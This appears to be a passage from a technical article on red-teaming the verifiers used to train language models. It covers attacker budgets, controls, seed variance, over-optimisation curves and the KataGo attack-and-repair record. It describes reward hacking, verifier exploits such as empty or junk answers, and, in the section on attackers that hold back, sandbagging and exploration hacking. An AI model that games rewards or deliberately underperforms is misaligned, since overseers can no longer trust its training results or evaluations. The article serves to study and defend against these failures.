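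Search during the attack can also turn a low success rate into a high one. Suppose the verifier has a 2% chance of accepting each of an attacker's solutions, independently of the others. If the attacker can write 64 solutions to a problem and submit the one with the highest score, it will fool the verifier on about 73% of problems, because $1-0.98^{64}\approx0.73$. In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to resemble each other, so the gain would usually be smaller.

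Timbers and colleagues showed how much the training procedure can matter when they attacked two versions of an AlphaZero-style Go program. An attacker trained directly against the full programs won roughly 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. They then tried a curriculum, training the attacker first against a program that looked ahead by simulating one line of play per move, then against one that simulated 10, and so on up to the full 800. Its win rate rose to around 90%. The programs had the same weaknesses throughout, but the attacker had to train against easier opponents first to find them.

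The verifiers from earlier rounds of a prover-verifier game can serve as a curriculum for an attacker. The attacker could learn to beat the round-0 verifier, then continue against round 1, and so on to the final one. This might also help when training directly against the final verifier makes no initial progress. In the 2020 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues report that their attack on a chess program failed because the attacker had no initial exploit to build on. They also found that the number of simulations in the attacker's own search made a very large difference.

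### Learned and hand-designed attacks on poker programs

Poker allows a more direct test of an attack, because researchers can calculate the best possible result against some players and measure how much of it the attack achieves. In several small games, the attacks that Timbers and colleagues trained in 2020 achieved between about 86% and 99.6% of the best possible result. That is impressive, but these games are all far simpler than a language model's choice of what to write.

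They also compared their method with *local best response*, a hand-designed attack on poker programs described in *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020). This attack uses the target's known strategy and past bets to work out which cards the target is likely to hold. It then picks the action that would earn the most if both players only checked or called for the rest of the hand. It looks only one action ahead and does not learn. The learned attack searches deeper and uses a neural network to estimate how good a position is.

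The targets in the comparison were very weak players of heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. One always calls, and the other picks its actions at random. The 2020 text describes the game as no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, but the table caption says limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. The caption is right. Timbers and colleagues published a revised version in 2022 that labels the comparison as limit hold'em, and the results for local best response match the earlier ones. The exact values fit this too. An opponent can win at most 2.33 big blinds per hand from the always-calling player in that table, adding up both seats, whereas in no-limit the figure is around 50. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.)

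The revision also changed the results of the learned attack. The table shows each attack's winnings as a share of the best possible.

| Target | Learned attack, 2020 version | Learned attack, 2022 version | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 97% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 99% | 90% | 65% |

In both versions, local best response does better against the player that always calls, and the learned attack does better against the random one. This is because local best response assumes that the target will call until the end of the hand. That is true of the first player but not of the random one, against which the attack misses a third of the available winnings. The learned attack makes no such assumption, but it has to discover everything by training, and in 2020 it missed almost a third of what it could have won from the player that always calls. An experimenter who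 ran only one of these attacks would have been misled about one of the targets.

The same kind of attack can give very different results depending on its settings. Timbers and colleagues cite earlier tests of local best response on Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program. The attack won 0.76 big blinds per hand when it could choose freely among 56 bet sizes. It won about five times as much, 3.76, when it had to check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds, presumably because its assumption about the rest of the hand is least accurate early on. The learned attack won 1.26 against a reconstruction of Slumbot, which is more than the unrestricted version won but only a third of what the manually restricted one did.

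In another cited case, the same attack on the same poker program went from winning 0.05 big blinds per hand to losing 0.87 when only the allowed bet sizes changed. That is worse than folding every hand, which would lose 0.75.

Li and colleagues tested their own poker program with local best response, which lost about 0.34 big blinds per hand over 40,000 hands. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the program flawless, but they take it as a sign of low exploitability. That reading seems too generous, because an attacker that copied the program's strategy would break even on average if the two alternated seats. Local best response did worse than that, so its loss adds no information about how the program would do against its strongest possible opponent.

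The old sneaky prover's success rate sets a similar minimum for tests of verifiers. Suppose the final verifier accepts 10% of the old prover's wrong solutions but only 4% of a new attacker's. The best available estimate of the worst case is still at least 10%, and the new attacker is probably badly trained.

Since each attack gives a lower bound, the highest result is the most informative, and averaging would hide it. It makes sense to run several attackers that differ as much as possible, including a sneaky attacker, a score-only one, attackers trained from different starting models, and a search that treats each problem separately. Copies of one attacker would tend to miss the same weaknesses. The strongest attack, like a selected checkpoint, should be measured again on new problems. A report should also list the failed attacks so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

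### Testing the attack on verifiers with known flaws

A positive control is a run of the same attack on a verifier that is known to be weak. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the final verifier is not evidence that the final verifier is robust. Verifiers from the first round of a game work well as the weak verifier, since they have the same size and architecture as the final one but have never trained on deceptive solutions.

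Lyu and colleagues ran a positive control, which showed that their attack was weak. They used a fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues had already shown models could exploit. The attacker that had not seen any junk in fine-tuning produced only five junk answers in 76,800 attempts against this verifier and never learned to exploit it. Attackers that had not seen junk also failed in all three runs against the judge that accepted one type of junk answer on 90% of problems. Without the control, those failures might have been taken as evidence that the judge was robust. Lyu and colleagues also built a judge with a very broad flaw, which accepted any answer outside the required format. An attacker began exploiting it at around step 150, so the training procedure was working.

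Beating a control with an easy flaw, such as the collaboratively trained verifiers of Anil and colleagues, is little evidence that an attacker can find harder flaws. In Leduc poker, a very small variant of the game, Timbers and colleagues compared a player that always folds with a program that had gone through a few rounds of a standard equilibrium-finding method. Their exact exploitability was almost the same, at 1 and 1.01, but the attacker's learning curves showed that the second was harder to exploit. An attacker could easily exploit a control like the first player and still miss a flaw like the second's.

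Controls with flaws that range from easy to hard to find would be more informative. The experimenter could take copies of the final verifier and train each to accept one kind of error, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing case in a proof. Some copies would accept the error on most problems and others on one in a hundred. If someone who didn't know about the planted flaws ran the attack on ten copies and found the flaw in seven, that would suggest $d$ is around 0.7 for flaws of this kind. Ten copies would give only a rough estimate, and natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Nobody appears to have done this for a verifier trained in a prover-verifier game.

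A negative control is an attack on a verifier that is known to be sound. For school mathematics, the experimenter can replace the verifier with a program that checks answers exactly against a carefully checked key. No attacker should then get a wrong answer accepted, so any apparent success points to an error in the labels or the measurements. The control is particularly useful for score-only attackers, whose success Kirchner and colleagues defined as a fall in accuracy below 20%. If accuracy also collapses when the reward comes from an exact checker, the training is unstable and the collapse isn't evidence of an exploit.

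Exact checkers exist for few of the tasks that people want verifiers for, so the negative control is often only a verifier that nobody has managed to fool. Lyu and colleagues used a judge that accepted each of their junk answers on at most 0.4% of problems, and no attacker exploited it. This shows that their procedure doesn't find exploits in every verifier, but the judge may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

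### Attackers that hold back

An attacker can fail because it can't find an exploit, but a language model might also fail because it avoids doing what training would reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. If every attempt in a GRPO group is deliberately poor and earns the same reward, training has nothing to reinforce. The reward curve stays flat, as it would if the attacker were trying its best against a sound verifier. A model could also hold back only partly, letting training reinforce a minor exploit while it avoids a more serious one.

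To test whether this could work, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform on certain biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to restore the missing ability, while the models kept their performance on other tasks. In earlier work that they describe, reinforcement learning had mostly recovered hidden abilities, but those models had learned to imitate a weaker model. The new ones reasoned about their tasks and deliberately underperformed. Jang and colleagues point out that the problem could undermine safety arguments that depend on training models to debate each other.

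Supervised fine-tuning worked much better: the ability quickly returned when Jang and colleagues trained their models on ordinary examples of the tasks being done well. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained a mix of normal models and models that secretly underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to tell them apart. Training on a single correct example of the affected task restored full performance in every underperforming model. Training on examples from tasks where the models weren't underperforming did not help, and neither did training the models not to refuse requests.

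Supervised examples don't depend on the model's own attempts, which probably explains why they succeed where reinforcement learning fails. They also address the simpler problem in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker almost never produced an exploit, even though it wasn't hiding anything. In both cases, then, a sensible precaution is to start the attack by fine-tuning on convincing wrong solutions to the same kind of problem. No one has published a test of whether this brings out a model's full ability to deceive a verifier. If the best known deceptions are mediocre, fine-tuning on them may only teach the attacker to produce similar ones.

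The remedy also might not work on a model that had developed such a strategy by itself. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning, and they studied only ten models. The normal models' performance also sometimes rose after training, so a rise after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model had been holding back.

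There is little evidence that current models deliberately suppress their exploration during real training. Jang and colleagues found that leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about doing so when they had enough information about their training, but were more able to form such plans than inclined to act on them. Monitors that read a model's reasoning or actions also detected models that had been deliberately trained to suppress exploration. A more ordinary worry is that the attacker may be reluctant to write a deceptive proof, or may make its errors easy to spot, simply because most language models are trained to be honest and helpful. Reading a sample of the attacker's early solutions would help reveal this. If they contain refusals, disclaimers or obvious mistakes, the attack is weaker than the model's general ability suggests.

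### Stronger provers

A verifier that passes the test has resisted attackers built from particular models. Let $S_1$ be the set of strategies available to one generation of provers and $S_2$ a larger set that includes all of them. Then

$$\max_{s\in S_1}L(v,s)\le\max_{s\in S_2}L(v,s),$$

so the worst-case loss can only stay the same or rise when provers gain new strategies. A result for the first set places no upper limit on the loss for the second. This would be true even if the first test had been perfect and had found the strongest attacker in $S_1$.

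One reason to expect a rise is that stronger provers can write errors that the verifier can't check. A verifier that follows school algebra may catch every flaw a weak prover can write, then accept a stronger prover's false lemma because it can't follow the argument. Another reason is that a flaw the old provers rarely produced may be common in the output of new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier accepts a certain kind of bad argument 90% of the time. If the old model writes it once in 100,000 attempts, its exposure at 256 responses per step is about 0.002. If a new model writes it once in 100 attempts, the exposure is 2.3. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, attackers never exploited a type of junk with an exposure below 1.92. That threshold won't carry over to other settings, but in this example a verifier that appears safe with the old model is exploitable by the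 new one.

Something similar happened with one of the larger judges in that study, a 35-billion-parameter model released in 2026. It rejected nearly all of the junk but accepted one meaningless string on 84.7% of problems. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that an attacker with very few examples of that string in its fine-tuning data would not exploit the judge. An attacker that often wrote the string would have had a much better chance.

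A new model rarely keeps every habit of the old one. It may write better arguments but no longer produce the crude junk that fooled the verifier before, so the new attacker could do worse than the old one. Old attackers are therefore worth keeping and running alongside the new ones. The test has to be repeated whenever the verifier will judge a more capable prover, and the attacker should be at least as capable as that prover. This is difficult when the prover is already the strongest model available, because nobody can build the attacker from a stronger one. Extra search, the answer key and access to the verifier's weights can make up for some of the difference, but there is no established way to tell how much.

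## How training budget and number of runs limit what a failed attack shows

Kirchner and colleagues stopped training their attacker after 8,000 steps, and an attack that had failed by then might have succeeded soon after, or never. Statisticians call this kind of result *censored*. The same thing happens when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, because nobody knows how much longer they will live. A censored result gives a minimum for how much training that attacker would have needed to find an exploit in that run. It doesn't give a maximum or show that no exploit exists.

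Censored results also can't go into an ordinary average. Suppose five attackers train against the same verifier. Three succeed after 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 steps, and the other two still haven't succeeded by step 8,000. The three successes average 3,333 steps, but that leaves out the hardest cases. Counting the failures as 8,000 gives 5,200, which is only a lower bound on the true average. The median is exactly 5,000 no matter when, or whether, the last two would have succeeded, so it is a better summary as long as more than half of the attackers succeed.

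Some runs are too short to be informative. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats part of an earlier experiment on reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in ways its designers didn't intend. The original runs lasted about a million steps. The new ones lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, at most about 0.3% as long, and none showed hacking. The paper warns that the agents may have been undertrained, since an agent that fails at everything will also fail to hack. It therefore helps to check whether the attacker's reward rose during training. If it stayed flat, the attacker may have learned nothing, and its failure is very weak evidence about the verifier.

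### Steps, samples, compute and divergence

Training steps are the usual unit for an attack budget, but a step can include almost any number of responses. Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step, or 76,800 over 300 steps. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, used 16 per step, or 8,000 over 500 steps, which is about a tenth as many responses despite the longer run. A step count also leaves out the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model.

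Sample counts are easier to compare, and the number of samples largely determines whether the attacker finds a rare exploit. But a sample count doesn't measure how much the attacker learned from each sample. Someone who draws 8,000 solutions from an untrained model and keeps the most convincing ones uses as many samples as someone who trains on all 8,000. The count also doesn't measure how varied the samples were. Li and colleagues used 500 problems, so their 8,000 responses included only about 16 attempts at each.

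A third option is to report the attacker's compute as a share of the original training compute. That share depends on what counts as the original training. Kirchner and colleagues' 8,000-step attacks were twice as long as one round of prover training but half as long as the four rounds (16,000 steps) that led to the round-4 verifier. The share also doesn't show the attacker's size, and a larger model produces fewer samples for the same compute. No particular share is enough to rule out an exploit, since attackers have beaten strong Go programs with a small fraction of the compute used to train those programs.

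An experimenter can also state the budget as the attacker's Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting model, in nats. If the starting model writes an exploit with probability $p$, a model that always writes it must have a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$. This minimum is 9.2 nats for an exploit that appears once in 10,000 solutions and 13.8 nats for one that appears once in a million. An attacker that finished at 5 nats therefore can't have been using either exploit every time.

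A large divergence is less informative, because the attacker may have spent it on harmless changes of style. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence of best-of-$n$ is

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

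so choosing from 1,000 responses costs only about 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to achieve a similar effect, and Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare different methods. It doesn't transfer well between models either. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which trained models of three sizes with the same method, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was badly over-optimised at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

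### The chance of sampling an exploit

Suppose that the starting model writes a particular exploit once in 10,000 solutions. The chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n.$$

The chance of encountering the exploit at least once is about 10% with 1,000 samples, 55% with 8,000, and 95% with 30,000. An attack that used only 1,000 samples would most likely miss the exploit, even if the verifier would accept it every time.

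The formula for a training update shows why reinforcement learning can't make up for this. In its simplest form, an update based on $N$ solutions $z_1,\dots,z_N$ changes the model's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_i).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(z_i)$ is the model's probability of writing solution $z_i$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points towards weights that make $z_i$ more likely, and $A_i$ is positive for solutions that scored above average and negative for those below. An exploit the attacker hasn't written has no term in this sum, however highly the verifier would score it.

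Producing an exploit once is rarely enough for an attacker to learn it, because a single update usually raises the exploit's probability only slightly. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, attackers had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers of a given type before that exploit took hold. The 95% figure above is therefore the chance that the exploit appears at least once, and the chance of a successful attack could be much lower.

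The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because an exploit's probability doesn't stay fixed during training. Reinforcing one kind of solution makes similar ones more likely, so an attacker can approach an exploit gradually. Li and colleagues describe a run in which the model wrote coherent mathematics for about 150 steps before its answers quickly became shorter. By step 167, it was repeating a meaningless programming term, and from step 169 on, it wrote nothing. The verifier accepted both kinds of answer. The short answers probably led to the empty ones. If so, the starting model's rate of empty answers would have been a poor guide to what happened.

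In the same study, training failed to find a serious flaw in a verifier called Omni-Judge. Li and colleagues searched for short strings that a verifier would accept in place of a correct answer. On three of their four datasets, at least one string they collected fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of the problems. But when they trained a small model against Omni-Judge, the model never wrote strings of the kind that worked, and Omni-Judge rejected its empty and nonsensical answers, so that training run alone would have made the verifier look robust.

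### Identical attacks with different seeds

An attack can also succeed or fail by chance. Li and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model against a frozen 30-billion-parameter verifier, ten times on competition problems from MATH and ten times on grade-school problems from GSM8K, using a different random seed each time. The verifier checked whether the final answer matched a reference answer, and its yes-or-no verdict was the only reward, so this was a score-only attack. A run counted as collapsed if the verifier accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000 responses. Five runs collapsed on MATH and three on GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the MATH result in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning.

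The single run described above, which Li and colleagues present as an illustration, settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. Gupta and Joshi say the collapsed runs mostly did the same, but that one run doesn't show how long the other four took. Empty answers made up 88% of the wrong answers the verifier accepted, but that figure pools all 20 runs, and one GSM8K run produced 43% of the total.

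The number of collapsed runs also depends on the threshold. In the ten GSM8K runs, the verifier accepted 25, 36, 67, 70, 77, 95, 144, 236, 275 and 5,629 wrong answers. A threshold of 100 would have given four collapses instead of three, and a threshold of 300 would have given one. In the runs with 236 and 275, about 80% of the accepted answers were still right, the same as in the run with 144. Training went completely wrong only in the run with 5,629, where 7% of accepted answers were right. The spread is more informative than the count, because changing only the seed changed the number of wrong answers accepted by a factor of more than 200.

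The threshold can also hide exploitation altogether. When Li and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the verifier accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in the three runs. Reporting that none of the runs collapsed would be accurate, but misleading without the counts.

*hacktrace* (2026), which trained models to write code, shows another way to misread a small number of runs. With one training parameter set to 0, seven of ten seeds hacked the reward, passing nearly all of the visible tests but almost never the full set. Two runs broke down and passed nothing, and the last counted as honest but had learned very little, passing only 8% of the visible tests. Someone who recorded only whether hacking occurred would count these three runs as failed attacks, but none of them is much evidence that the reward is robust.

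With the same parameter set to 10, hacking occurred in none of the first five seeds but in two of the next five. An experimenter who had stopped after five runs, which is more than many studies include, would have reported that the change eliminated the problem. Gupta and Joshi note that several central results in their review rest on a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge.

### What repeated failures rule out

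Let $r$ be the chance that one run of an attack succeeds. If the runs are independent, the chance that $k$ of them all fail is $(1-r)^k$. The 95% upper limit on $r$ is the value at which that many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Runs, all of them failures | 95% upper limit on the chance that another run succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
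| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Three failed runs are compatible with an attack that works more than half the time. In the GSM8K experiment, the collapse rate was 30%. If that is the true rate, a researcher would see no collapse about 34% of the time with three seeds and about 3% of the time with ten.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned their verifier on strings that fool verifiers and repeated the experiment. None of the ten runs on each dataset collapsed, but the upper limit on the collapse rate for each dataset is still 26%. On GSM8K, the change from three collapses to none is weak evidence by itself that the fine-tuning helped. If it had made no difference and three of the 20 runs would have collapsed regardless, all three would have been in the original group about 11% of the time. The drop in the number of wrong answers accepted is more convincing. The median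 fell from 86 to 17, and no run with the fine-tuned verifier exceeded 68.

These limits apply only to another run of the same attack at the same length. Ten failures at 8,000 steps don't limit the chance of success at 80,000 steps, or with a different model or reward. When compute is scarce, evaluators have to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. Short runs are better if attackers tend to get stuck early, because each restart is another chance to take a different path. Long runs are better if the exploit takes a long time to learn, because ten short runs would all fail for the same reason. Li and colleagues' results suggest that restarts would have been worthwhile in their setting, since the runs that went wrong did so within 500 steps. Exploits may take much longer to find in a verifier that has already been through several rounds of adversarial training, so at least one long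 run seems worthwhile.

A similar calculation applies to a single trained attacker, but it measures something else. Suppose that the experimenter tests the attacker's wrong solutions on $n$ new problems and the verifier accepts none of them. The 95% upper limit on that attacker's acceptance rate is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05\approx3$. With 1,000 problems, the limit is 0.3%. (If the solutions are repeated attempts at fewer problems, they aren't independent and the true limit is higher.)

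This limit is separate from the limit on successful runs. If three attackers each fail on 1,000 problems, the experimenter can be fairly sure that none of them would fool the verifier on more than 0.3% of problems. But a fourth attacker, trained with a new seed, could still have a 63% chance of finding an exploit and using it almost every time. Testing the three attackers on more problems would lower the 0.3% limit but not the 63% limit.

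### Over-optimisation curves

If the harm from training against an imperfect verifier followed a predictable curve, researchers could run a short attack and calculate what a longer one would do. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found such curves for reward models. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the standard of truth. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's labels on pairs of responses. They then optimised responses against each frozen proxy and tracked the gold score. The proxy corresponds to the verifier in a frozen-verifier test, and the model being optimised corresponds to a score-only attacker.

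The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted it with

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

for reinforcement learning, with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The starting model's score is defined as zero. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives this as the highest gold score, but it is the distance at which the peak occurs. The score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e\approx2.7$ times as far.

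In their reinforcement learning runs without a divergence penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By the fitted formula, a model that reached its best gold score after 1,000 steps would fall back to its starting score after about 2,700. An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 would see only improvement, and a short attack could be misleading in the same way.

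Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it predicted the results of a later experiment with up to 60,000 well. They made this prediction in advance, but it extended the divergence only from about 6 nats to about 10. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from smaller divergences to larger ones, but they don't describe that as an advance prediction. They warn that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

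Later work supports the shape of the curves more than the use of one curve to predict another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit. But fitting existing data is easier than predicting what happens at a larger budget.

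Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the proxy's training data, which the 2022 curves don't specify. For a proxy trained on $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$, they found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

They proved this for a simplified model and found a close fit in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The formula implies that $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as much data would support only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Going further risks over-optimising. A curve fitted to one verifier therefore can't simply be reused for another trained on a different amount of data.

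These curves show averages, which can hide what happens on individual problems. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top response was about a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model is evidently fallible too.

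An exploit can also appear too suddenly for a smooth curve to predict. In the run that ended in empty answers, the model wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps and then stopped writing anything within the next 20. A curve fitted to the first 150 steps would probably not have predicted this. Over-optimisation curves can help an experimenter choose a budget large enough to reach the point where similar verifiers have failed, but even with these curves, a failed short attack isn't evidence that a much longer one would fail.

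### What to report about a failed attack

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train models with imperfect verifiers. They ask for the verifier's exact version, its error rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training, a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward, the final checkpoint as well as the best one, and the number of seeds or the variance between them. All of this is useful for a failed attack, but a reader also needs to know how hard the attacker tried. A report should therefore add:

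- the attacker's starting model, its reward and its access to the verifier
- the budget in steps, samples and compute, along with the final divergence from the starting model
- the criterion of success, and the highest false-acceptance rate that any attacker reached, even if it fell short of the criterion
- every run that was started, including runs that broke down, with unsuccessful ones recorded as "more than 8,000 steps" and not as "not exploitable"
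- how often the starting model writes known exploits, and in how many samples
- the result of a positive control with the same budget.

A summary could be short, as in this example with invented numbers: "We trained ten sneaky attackers for 8,000 steps each, with 256 solutions per step. None met our success criterion, so the 95% upper limit on the chance that another run of this length would succeed is 26%. The best attacker got 31 of 1,000 wrong solutions accepted on new problems. With the same settings, all three attackers we trained against the round-0 verifier succeeded within 1,500 steps."

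## Repairing the verifier and training another attacker

A successful attack produces wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. An experimenter can add these to the verifier's training data, retrain and freeze the verifier, and then train another attacker from a new start. Each round of Kirchner and colleagues' game worked much the same way, and their attackers needed more steps in later rounds.

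The retrained verifier should pass two quick checks before the new attack. It should reject the old attacker's solutions to problems that were not in its new training data. If it doesn't, there is little point in looking for other exploits yet. It should also still accept the helpful prover's correct solutions, which is less likely if all of its new training examples are incorrect solutions.

The amount of training the next attacker needs to succeed then gives some idea of why the last attack worked. If each new attacker needs more training than the one before, the verifier is still improving, so the original training was probably unfinished. If attackers can still use the old exploit after the same amount of training, the verifier may be too limited to detect it, or the training method may be failing. If the verifier now rejects the old exploit but a new attacker finds a different kind with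 as little training, the verifier has learned to detect one family of errors without getting better at checking solutions in general.

A simple model shows how far to trust these readings. Suppose the verifier has $m$ flaws, and at each step an attacker has a small chance $\lambda_i$ of finding flaw $i$, whatever it has tried before. The expected number of steps to the first success is roughly

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_m}.$$

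If a verifier has 100 equally findable flaws and an attacker needs 1,000 steps on average to find one, repairing one flaw raises the average to about 1,010 steps, a change too small to notice among the differences between seeds. If there were only two such flaws, repairing one would double the average. The average would also double with 100 flaws if the repaired one accounted for half of the attacker's total chance of success. Attackers tend to find the easiest flaws first, so the average can rise steeply in early rounds while most flaws remain.

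### Two attacks on KataGo

The most detailed public record of this loop comes from work on the board game Go from 2022 to 2024. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It can choose moves with its neural network alone or search ahead first, and search is usually measured in *visits* per move.

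Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to beat it. The attacker started from random weights and played against gradually stronger versions of KataGo. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It had trained for 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 chip), or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It claimed a small corner of the board and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, as if the game were won, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that contained enemy stones. Human scoring would have reversed the result, as with the exploit that Timbers and colleagues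 found. But KataGo had trained on these computer rules and was set to play by them, so passing was a real mistake.

The repair was a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The passing attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The repaired program was nearly as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unrepaired one when neither used search.

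Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the repaired program, again starting from random weights, and it found a completely different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, against the version without the passing rule. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

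The cyclic attacker needed 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put this at just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later put it at 10%, because they estimated that KataGo had used more compute. The second attack took over 100 times as much compute as the first, but most of it went into beating KataGo when it used search, which the passing attacker never learned to do beyond a few visits. Tseng and colleagues report that a checkpoint from 164 GPU-days into the run could already beat KataGo at a single visit. Against a target without search, then, the repair multiplied the compute needed by about eight. That checkpoint had not yet discovered the cyclic strategy, so it must have been winning in some other way.

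### Why it matters that the attackers lose to amateurs

Both attackers play Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat them both. The cyclic attacker ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

The attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they lose to amateurs. Their wins must therefore come from particular weaknesses in KataGo. These weaknesses are easy to avoid, since an amateur who sees the ring forming can capture the small group inside it before the ring is in danger. Wins through better play would have shown only that KataGo plays imperfectly, which everyone knew, and anyone could get them by training a copy of KataGo for longer.

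A prover can also earn a high score by being right, so judging a verifier requires checking whether the solutions it accepts are wrong and how hard the errors are to see. A verifier that accepts a false lemma that experts would also miss may have reached its limit. One that accepts "5 times 9 is 36" has a weakness more like KataGo's, because it fails an easy check. The attempts to repair KataGo suggest that even this kind of weakness is not easy to repair.

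### Repairs that worked only against old attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original cyclic attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same strategy. They noted that each gain in win rate took more compute than before the repair, and thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute.

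Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions, and their results don't support that hope. In the table, "extra training" means the training each attacker needed beyond that of the older cyclic attacker it started from.

| KataGo version | Extra attacker training | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% |

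The May 2024 version had trained on positions from the attacks on its predecessor, and this training worked very well against those attackers. The win rate of the December 2023 cyclic attacker fell from 65% to 3%. But adapting an older attacker to the new version took only about a quarter as much extra training as the previous adaptation had. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December 2023 attack was slow because of its long sequence of practice opponents and an unlucky choice of ring, so they don't conclude that KataGo had become easier to exploit. Even so, these figures give no sign that the training needed for a new attack was becoming prohibitive.

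These attackers all inherited the cyclic strategy, so their training shows how much compute it takes to adapt an exploit that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues also trained one from the early checkpoint that didn't use the strategy. With about 6% of KataGo's training compute, it learned another new exploit and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repetition blocked the recapture. This exploit worked less well when KataGo searched more, but finding a different kind of error with so little compute is what one would expect after a local repair.

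### Nine rounds of attack and repair

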